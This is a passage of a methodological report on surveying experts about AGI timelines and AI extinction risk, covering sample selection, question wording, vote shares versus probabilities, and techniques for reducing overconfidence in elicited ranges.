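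People who work on existential risk expect AGI much sooner. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field. In February 2026, their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports an even earlier median, 2030, from the 2025 round of a yearly online survey, which had more than 400 volunteer participants. The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, and about half of that round's questions were about AI's performance on tests related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* People who find the scenario plausible were probably more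 likely to take part.

| Group | When asked | How they came to take part | What counts as AGI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Invited, mainly for their research, job or policy role | Commercial AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost; most panellists must agree | 2050, if before 2100 |
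| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Invited for their forecasting record | Same as above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Attended a meeting on existential risk | AI able to automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| AI Futures survey volunteers | 2025 round | Chose to fill in an open online survey | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
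| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Invited as authors at leading AI venues | Unaided machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |

The definitions explain part of the gap, but each is harder to meet in some ways. The Summit's is harder in that it includes physical work and requires AI to be cheaper than people. One attendee would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. LEAP's is harder in that it covers every non-physical occupation and requires a product on sale that most panellists recognise as AGI. Nobody can say exactly how many years each difference adds, and small changes of wording moved dates by decades in the AI Impacts survey.

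Two of the surveys asked similar questions about extinction, and their results are better evidence that selection matters. The Summit attendees' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, while the AI Impacts survey's medians for three versions of a similar question were 5% or 10%. The Summit's organisers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated work. One reader commented that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career in AI safety. Another estimated that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers replied that the attendees held a wide range of views. A minister who hears that "AI safety leaders" expect AGI by 2033 should treat the date as the view of people who chose their work partly because they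 expect AGI soon, though this does not show that LEAP's later date is correct.

### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could contact who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered payment, typically $50, and sent several reminders. About 15% of those invited took part, and 95% of these finished the survey.

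Critics told Scientific American that the survey leaned towards alarm. Dietterich complained that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers ignore emailed survey invitations, so the respondents are more junior or keener to be heard. Others objected to the survey's funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

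Grace and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Seniority made little difference to the probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, and authors from the four venues added in 2023 held similar views to those from the original two. The team also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate made the results less alarming.

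In *FAQ*, her October reply to critics, Grace (2025) argues that the 5% median cannot be due to concerned researchers responding in greater numbers. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and the median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or very little thought. She adds that the University College London survey of AI researchers' worries had a response rate of only 4%. But she accepts that some bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more to see whether those who need a larger incentive hold different views.

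In answer to a question about AI's long-run impact, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If researchers who held that view were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest (58/42), they would make up less than half of those invited, and the true median would be below 5%. A difference of that size is quite possible, given the gap in response rates between men and women. Grace's comparison makes it less likely, although people who have thought little about AI risk may still differ in general optimism, which could affect whether they respond. Even if the concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, however, nearly a third of those invited would hold the view. The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but weaker evidence for the exact median.

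### Knowledge of the risks and concern about them

Organisers who seek people familiar with arguments about AI risk may end up with people worried about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at one leading conference, and estimates that 10% responded. The answers formed two clusters, with AI seen as a tool people can control in one and as an agent they may not be able to control in the other.

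Respondents who knew more about AI safety research tended to be more concerned. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The paper's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all. Familiarity with the term correlated at −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

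Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the risks, which would produce the same correlation. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and they could account for much of the pattern. Field also had respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no significant change in their opinions. This result does not support the idea that information alone would persuade sceptics, although a short passage is a weak test and 24 people dropped out before the final third of the survey. Organisers can recruit people from both clusters, brief them on the same evidence and report whether their answers still differ.

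### Company staff and other interests

Staff of AI companies often see results months before anyone else. In LEAP's eighth round, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. In April, an Anthropic employee who had already worked with that model would have had a large advantage over outsiders.

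The same employee may own shares whose value depends on what investors believe about AI. Company interests can also lead people to overstate what AI will do and understate the harm it might cause. Murphy and colleagues note that heads of leading AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. LEAP's experts gave an average probability of 23% to the rapid-progress scenario that best matches some of those claims. The company leaders may have better evidence, a stronger motive to exaggerate, or both, and an outsider can't tell which from the predicted dates alone.

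LEAP's industry participants gave much the same forecasts as its other experts, which suggests that many people in the industry do not share their leaders' expectations. But only 3.5% of the industry professionals on LEAP's recruitment list took part (57 of 1,640), compared with 11% of the policy researchers. The organisers' main conclusions did not change when they reweighted the answers to match the known characteristics of the people they had meant to sample, but reweighting cannot correct for characteristics they do not know, such as who has used an unreleased model.

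A commissioning body can use what AI company staff know without giving their forecasts undue weight. It can ask them to brief the whole panel on any evidence they are free to share, and then publish the results with and without their answers. It should check where each panellist works now, since academics often move to companies. LEAP's organisers reclassify panellists who make this move.

The organisers should declare their own interests too. Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism, helped pay for both LEAP and the AI Impacts survey. The Institute for Security and Technology ran its survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Grace says she has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys is easy to find. Readers can't verify her motives, but her team has published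 its questions and anonymised data for others to reanalyse.

Publishing the panellists' names lets readers check their competence and interests. One person who commented on the Summit survey put little trust in anonymous AI safety "experts". But employees may be unwilling to contradict their company in public, and some experts find it harder to change their minds under their own names. Organisers can publish a list of panellists, with their employers and financial interests, while keeping individual answers anonymous. This works poorly if a small panel has only one company employee, because readers may recognise that person's answers from the reasons given.

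## Writing the questions

Organisers need questions that every panel member will read the same way. A question is usable if two informed people would agree afterwards on the answer, whatever they had forecast. This is a practical version of EPA's requirement that questions be precise.

### Making a question about AGI usable

"When will AGI arrive?" fails this test because two people who watched the same AI system at work could disagree for years about whether it was AGI. Organisers can improve the question by specifying the capability, reliability, cost, date and judge.

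**Capability.** "AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work" doesn't specify which people or which work. Organisers could instead require the system to match the median professional's 2025 performance on at least 90% of the desk tasks in each of 50 listed occupations. The year matters because professionals who use AI will improve, so matching "current professionals" would become harder over time.

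**Reliability.** A system that drafts a sound contract four times out of five can do the task in one sense, but a law firm could not let it work unchecked. In a 2025 question about the pace of AI progress, LEAP's organisers typically required a system to be at least as reliable as people who did the same task professionally that year.

**Cost.** Without a cost limit, a demonstration costing $1 million per contract would count. The same LEAP question capped computing cost at a human professional's salary for the same working time, while LEAP's 2026 question about AGI allowed five times the cost of human labour.

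Organisers must also say whether the system has to exist or only be possible to build. In the AI Impacts survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it. That definition separates what AI can do from what employers adopt, but nobody can observe what a laboratory could have built. Requiring a product on sale makes the answer easier to check, but leaves out systems that a company keeps for its own use.

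Asking when an event will happen assumes that it will, so someone who thinks it may never happen has to invent a year. Organisers can instead ask for the probability that it happens by a fixed date, or do as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026 and ask for the probability that AGI comes before 2100, then for the year if it does.

**Judge.** In 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The organisers planned to ask five specialist mathematicians whether AI's part in a solution was original, important and probably impossible without AI, and to accept the majority's answer. If there was no credible report of a solution, the answer would be "no" by default.

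With these choices, the question might read: "What is the probability that, on 31 December 2035, an AI system on sale to the public will do at least 90% of the desk tasks in each of the 50 occupations listed below, as well and as reliably as the median US professional did in 2025, and at no greater cost? A panel of nine people, named below, will decide by majority vote in 2036 after seeing test results." The panel might still find the case close, but the forecasters know in advance how the question will be settled.

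Such precision takes work. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says the team behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent about six months on definitions. Existing definitions of harm from AI ranged from people being annoyed by it to human extinction, and the team's definition of an AI catastrophe was three pages long. A precise question can still leave out what the official needs to know, as the Metaculus question about university exams did.

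The background information can be faulty too. When LEAP's panellists forecast the share of US working hours that AI would assist in 2030, the organisers told them that the share in late 2024 was 2%. A later version of the underlying research put it at about 4%. The experts' median forecast was 18%, and nobody knows whether it would have been different had they been given the higher figure.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

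Questions that seem to mean the same thing can get very different answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked two groups different questions about human-level AI. They asked 1,714 people to estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another 774 to estimate when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

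An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

The two questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, and a framing effect may be only part of it.

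*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, presents the gap as a framing effect. It also describes the earlier date as the point when machines can do most professions as well as a typical person, but the respondents were judging every task, which is a harder standard. Readers of the review would not learn this, which is a good reason to print the full question wording beside any date.

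Grace and colleagues also tested two ways of asking when a milestone would be reached. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching it to hit 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it by three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The second format produced later forecasts, as it had in 2016 and 2022. When asked about machines doing every task, respondents given the second format forecast a 50% chance twice as many years away.

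| What the AI Impacts respondents estimated in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every task, both formats combined | 24 |
| Same question, naming years for set probabilities | 17 |
| Same question, naming probabilities for set years | 34 |
| Machines can do every occupation, both formats combined | 93 |

The method of calculation may explain some of the difference between formats. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Someone who gives a 40% chance at 50 years never names a date for a 50% chance, so the team has to take that date from the fitted curve.

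The team also approached the question indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. The median projection, which assumes a constant rate of progress, reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the direct answers about tasks and far from the answer about occupations, but it doesn't account for any acceleration and covers one research area at a time.

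Changes in forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the forecast dates, provided that the organisers keep the wording the same. In 2023, the format that produced longer estimates gave 34 years, which was still shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Researchers therefore expected a shorter wait than they had a year earlier, even though nobody can say which format better captured their expectations.

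Asking for a year creates another problem because the answers have no upper limit, so a few very late ones can dominate the mean. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, 377 members of the public predicted which year the public would name. Their median answer was 2050, but their mean was 2118.

### Percentages and odds

The format of a question can change answers much more when the event is very unlikely. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, 912 college graduates, recruited online from the general public, gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

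In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails, death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median probability of extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. A precaution with a break-even probability of 0.04% would look well worth its cost at 5% and pointless at 1 in 15 million.

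The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it cannot show which change mattered more. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the rarest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, the 1 in 15 million figure measures their beliefs no better than the 5% figure does.

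At the time of that interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The effect is probably smaller for them, since they are more used to probabilities and many had already formed a view on extinction. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If a change of format divided the AI experts' median of 3% by only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

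Researchers can test which question format gives more accurate answers by asking about rare events whose frequency they know. Karger tried this on the interviewer, who first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, the interviewer changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and Karger said the institute did not yet know whether such comparisons help on average. Results for deaths from stings, which happen every year, also may not apply to an event that has never happened.

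Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes from AI as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The organisers varied the wording within one survey, so a reader can attribute the spread mainly to wording.

Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, whereas the AI researchers' median had been 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, and they picked a range instead of writing a number. The adapted question also had an extra qualification, and more than two years of AI progress had passed between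 the surveys, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

### LEAP's scenario question

In LEAP's first round, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the overall pace of AI progress. Panellists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030.

- In "slow progress", AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.
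- In "moderate progress", AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and write novels that need only normal editing. Robots can load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people.
- In "rapid progress", AI can match or surpass the best human minds. It can write a prize-worthy novel and complete years of research in days, weeks or months.

The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which description fits best. In 2025, panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one. The average expert predicted 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". These figures are predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities of each outcome. But when Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they reported a 23% chance of rapid progress and contrasted it with company leaders' predictions.

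#### Why a vote share is not a probability

Suppose one panellist, Ana, sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it comes, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it and choose "rapid". If it does not, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average forecast for the share choosing "rapid" is therefore 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another panellist, Ben, is sure that progress will be mixed and that 26% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both write 26%, although Ana sees a 20% chance that "rapid" wins the vote and Ben sees none.

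Ana also has to decide whether to write 26% or 10%, the share she thinks most likely. The best answer depends on how the estimate is scored, and few people would work it out in the middle of a survey. The institute said it would score single-number estimates by their squared error, under which 26% has the best expected score. If it had used absolute error instead, 10% would have been best.

Election forecasters face the same problem. Barnfield and colleagues note that forecasters must know the variance of their estimates to turn predicted vote shares into probabilities with any precision. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote in a two-way race. The candidate has about an 84% chance of winning if the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and over 99% if the standard deviation is 2 points.

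An expected vote share is the probability that a panellist picked at random will choose "rapid". It equals the probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel will vote correctly or its errors cancel out. The 23% is an expected vote share only if the experts answered the question as written. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it, and others may have done the same, so the 23% may be an average of answers to different questions.

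#### The correction and the "slow" scenario

Critics pointed out the mistake online, and the institute corrected the paper within about a month. The revised text says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". This matches the question, but it is still unclear what each respondent meant. Karger replied that the error had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. That is fair to the paper as a whole, which covered 18 questions. But this was one of the few about AI progress in general, and an official wanting to compare experts with company leaders would probably have quoted it.

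One critic also objected that the "slow" scenario described a great deal of progress. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. A panellist who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no lower option, and the label may have led people to treat a large advance as the minimum. The paper's summary added to the confusion by describing "slow" as a plateau close to current abilities.

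One of the paper's authors replied in a personal capacity that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The instructions acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions and that some abilities might advance faster than others. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents had complained that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario.

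The defence justifies offering only three options, but a vote for "slow" can still mean anything from stagnation to useful household robots. If one reader thinks a description has already come true and another thinks it nearly impossible by 2030, they are not judging the same thing. Bundling software with robots makes this worse, because AI could pass the "moderate" description in software while robots fall short of the "slow" one. Each panellist would then have to decide which counts for more.

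LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The answers still depend partly on when panellists expect their colleagues to be convinced. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045.

### Using a panel's judgement in place of data

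Intersubjective resolution means settling a question by the judgement of a group of informed people when no data can settle it. Designers use it because some important outcomes, such as "rapid progress", do not appear in official statistics. Without a way to settle such questions, designers could not identify or reward accurate forecasters. The institute formally classed the 2030 vote as "ground truth" because the vote itself is the outcome to be forecast, but it serves the same purpose as intersubjective resolution.

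Karger gave another reason for asking about the panel. A panellist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. US elections provide some support for this. In 77 state-level presidential contests between 1952 and 2008, surveys pointed to different winners depending on whether people said how they would vote or whom they expected to win. The expectations were right in 60. But voters know something about how their friends will vote, whereas AI experts have no such information about a vote in 2030.

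A related method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters before the outcome is known, which is useful for questions about 2100. Forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to those of a separate, skilled group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to this method, to ordinary scoring against the true answer, or to neither. People under reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those under ordinary scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant. They spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

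Reciprocal scoring has a weakness when the skilled group may be wrong. Suppose an AI company employee has seen unpublished results and puts the chance of some accident at 30%, but expects the skilled group, which has not seen them, to say 5%. The employee will earn the most by answering 5%. The method therefore discourages people from reporting private evidence, which is the reason to consult them.

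The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the participants who did this best gave much lower probabilities of extinction by 2100. The most accurate fifth of superforecasters gave 0.4% and the least accurate fifth gave 7%, while the figures for experts were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the accurate predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best.

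Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low probabilities, so anyone who gave a high one and made this assumption would predict the others' forecasts badly, whether or not the high probability was justified. The tournament participants who believed most strongly in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts of it. Skill at predicting other participants' forecasts is therefore weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

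### Finding and reporting the effects of wording

The easiest precaution is a pilot test. The organisers give a draft to a few people from the same professions as the panel and ask each to explain the question in their own words. They can also describe imaginary futures and ask how the question would be settled in each. For the invented AGI question, an AI system might pass in 49 of the 50 occupations, or meet the standard but go off sale in December 2035. If the testers disagree, the question needs more work. Pilots don't catch every problem. Despite extensive vetting, forecasters read a LEAP question about the use of AI in schools in opposite ways, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop it.

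In a large survey, the organisers can test the effect of wording by giving each of two versions of a question to a random half of the sample. The versions should differ in only one way, unlike those in the comparison of tasks with occupations and in the extinction experiment. Each half must also be large enough to detect a difference. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 years, the organisers need about 140 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-year difference between the averages.

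A panel of twelve is too small to split between two question formats, but each expert can answer in both. An expert might say that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and later give it a 30% chance of arriving by 2045. The interviewer can then point out the contradiction and ask the expert to reconsider. For quantities such as the number of clerical jobs, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two suitable formats, in which experts give either a probability for each of several ranges or the median and other quantiles. The organisers should vary which format comes first, since the earlier answer may influence the later one.

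Using more than one question would also have helped with LEAP's scenarios. A critic suggested asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each scenario would win the vote, or for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. The institute could never score the answers about the scenarios, but it could score the forecasts of the vote, and readers could tell the two kinds of answer apart.

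The organisers should publish the result for each wording as well as any combined figure, so that officials can see whether the wording affects their decision. In the AI Impacts survey, the responses implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years under one question format and within 34 years under the other. A ministry whose training reform takes eight years could finish before either date. A 25-year reform would appear to finish in time under only the second format, so the ministry should not rely on the combined figure of 24 years.

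## Drawing out a probability distribution and limiting overconfidence

Experts who read a question correctly still tend to be overconfident. The true value falls outside their ranges far more often than they expect.

### How often the ranges miss

Granger Morgan and Max Henrion measured overconfidence with a surprise index. Researchers ask people for a range that has a 98% chance of containing some known quantity, such as the distance between two places, and count how often the true value falls outside it. If people were well calibrated, the index would be 2%. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan counts 21 such studies with more than 10,000 questions in total. The US government's Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) reports that the index ran from 5% to 50%. People were also overconfident near the centre of their distributions, where their 50% intervals typically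 contained the true value only 20–40% of the time.

These were laboratory studies of well-known quantities, so they don't show directly how specialists do in their own field. Physicists have also made this mistake. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the margin of error around the recommended value for the speed of light excluded today's best estimate. That margin was one standard deviation, which should exclude the true value about a third of the time. A single miss would therefore prove little, but CCSP reports similar results for other physical constants, including the charge and mass of the electron.

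For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Each person gave four ranges, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the outcome at the end of the year.

| Quantity forecast for the end of 2020 | Experts whose range contained it | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public sample |
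|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

The median expert expected 30,000 UK deaths, but the official count was 75,346. The survey cannot give a general rate of overconfidence, because all four questions concerned one pandemic and anyone who misjudged how the year would go was likely to miss several answers. Recchia and colleagues also recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 of them were epidemiologists. Even so, the experts did much better than the public, which suggests that expertise reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

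Some professions do better. In *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) cite research showing that weather forecasters are strikingly accurate. They attribute such results to fairly predictable tasks and constant feedback, but people who forecast the arrival of AGI have neither.

### Why people are too sure

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little from it. In an experiment that CCSP describes, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An AI company's predicted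 date for AGI could influence a panel in the same way. Experts may also anchor on their own best guess and set the limits of their range too close to it.

People also think an event is more likely if examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). In another experiment, Americans underestimated deaths from strokes, which rarely make the news, and overestimated deaths from botulism, which usually do. Morgan warns that detailed scenarios have a similar effect. Each added detail makes a story seem more probable, although it can only lower the story's probability. People then struggle to imagine other ways the same outcome could happen. An expert who has just read a vivid account of AI speeding up its own development may overlook slower paths.

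Experts may also prefer some answers to others. In University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman warn that experts' values, their mood and what they stand to gain or lose can all affect their judgement. For instance, an AI researcher who has publicly predicted AGI by 2030 may be reluctant to give a range that extends to 2060. CCSP, however, reports from experience that nearly all experts try to give their best judgement, partly because they may have to defend it to their peers. It acknowledges that earlier public statements, funders and political beliefs can still influence them. That experience comes largely from climate science, where few experts own shares whose price depends on the answer.

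### One interview from start to finish

Interviewers have a technique to counter each of these biases, though some are better supported by evidence than others. Suppose an engineer must estimate the year when a single AI data centre will first draw 5 gigawatts of power. She has already said that this is almost certain to happen, so she can give dates without allowing for "never".

Some weeks beforehand, the organisers send every panellist the same evidence pack. For this question, it might cover the largest existing sites, typical construction times, queues for grid connections, and earlier forecasts and their outcomes. A single prominent forecast could anchor the whole panel, so the organisers should include several that disagree, or none.

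The session begins with practice questions whose answers the interviewer knows. Some organisers choose neutral subjects such as sport or the weather, and others choose the experts' own field. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, suggest using both. If only six of the engineer's ten 90% intervals contain the true value, she has reason to widen her next one, since a well-calibrated person would get six or fewer only about 1% of the time. Wintle and colleagues report that this kind of feedback improved people's later estimates of species abundance, whereas just telling people the right answers tends not to help. Hanea, Hemming and Nane caution that, apart from some studies of undergraduates, no formal study has shown that training and feedback work in structured elicitations.

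The interviewer then asks for the extremes. Morgan recommends listing every development that might make the quantity high or low. The engineer thinks a shortage of transformers, local opposition or a fall in AI investment could delay the data centre, while on-site gas turbines could speed it up. She puts the earliest plausible year at 2029 and the latest at 2034. The interviewer asks for each limit separately to reduce overconfidence. In research cited in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), people who gave the limits separately were less overconfident than people who gave a single 80% range.

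Next, the engineer has to explain how she could be wrong. The interviewer asks her to imagine that it is 2035 and no such data centre exists, and to say what happened. She realises that companies might spread the work over several smaller sites, and moves her upper limit to 2036. The interviewer then asks her to imagine that the data centre was built earlier than she expected, and she moves her lower limit to 2028. Wintle and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which people's calibration improved when they had to give reasons against their own answers.

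She gives her median, 2031, only at this point. She then gives a 70% chance that the true year lies between 2028 and 2036. The interviewer points out that this implies a 30% chance of a year outside the range. To check the figure, the interviewer asks her to choose between two imaginary bets. One pays if the year falls within her range, and the other pays if she draws a red ball from a bag of seven red balls and three blue ones. If she clearly prefers one bet, 70% is not what she believes, and she should revise it.

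A second session a few weeks later can help further. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, averaging two estimates by the same person reduced error by 6%, and by 16% when the person gave the second estimate three weeks after the first.

Asking for the extremes first is popular, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. In three online experiments, Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned people to give their best guess either before or after their limits. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often they contained the true value. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, but only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant. The participants were members of the public answering alone, so an expert with a skilled interviewer might benefit more. Asking for the extremes first does no harm,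 but organisers should not rely on it to make the ranges wide enough.

### The four-step question

The engineer answered a version of the four-step question, in which the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. In the older three-point format, the organisers set the confidence level themselves, for example by asking for a range that the expert is 80% sure contains the truth. People tend to give ranges of about the same width whatever level the organisers name. According to Wintle and colleagues, ranges meant to be 90% intervals typically contain the answer half the time or less. Experts who choose their own level can say that they are only 60% or 70% confident in a range.

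In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the format in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 specialists, who predicted rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates. The team converted the answers to 80% intervals, 68% of which contained the true value. The specialists were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research.

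In two of the studies, the four-step question appeared to reduce overconfidence more than the three-point question did, by an estimated 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real benefit could be negligible or very large. Mandel and colleagues' participants also used the four steps, and their intervals, once converted to 80% intervals, contained the truth 62–67% of the time. Ranges obtained with this format are therefore still likely to be somewhat too narrow.

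Other question formats may reduce overconfidence more. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and asked people for the probability that the true value lay in each. People who had done this also considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer program that builds a range from people's choices instead of from values they state. In four experiments, the program greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods in which people state values directly.

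Experts are also better at judging a range than at producing one. Wintle and colleagues describe unpublished experiments, with 111 participants in total, in which people were about 7 percentage points less overconfident when they rated someone else's range than when they rated their own. An interviewer could easily use this by showing each panellist another panellist's range with the name removed.

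#### Ranges around a probability

The four steps suit quantities and dates. If the question is whether something will happen, the expert's answer is already a probability, and specialists disagree about whether to ask for a range around it. CCSP advises against this in most cases, because a probability already expresses uncertainty and there is no "true" probability for the range to contain. It makes an exception when two experts both say 30% but one knows far more than the other, since a range can reveal the difference.

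Hanea, Hemming and Nane would always ask for limits, because thinking about them may improve the best estimate, but they admit that researchers have hardly tested this. For a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe, they would use only the best estimate in later calculations. These limits can show how firmly an expert holds a view, but an analyst should not treat them as a credible interval.

### Converting ranges to a common level

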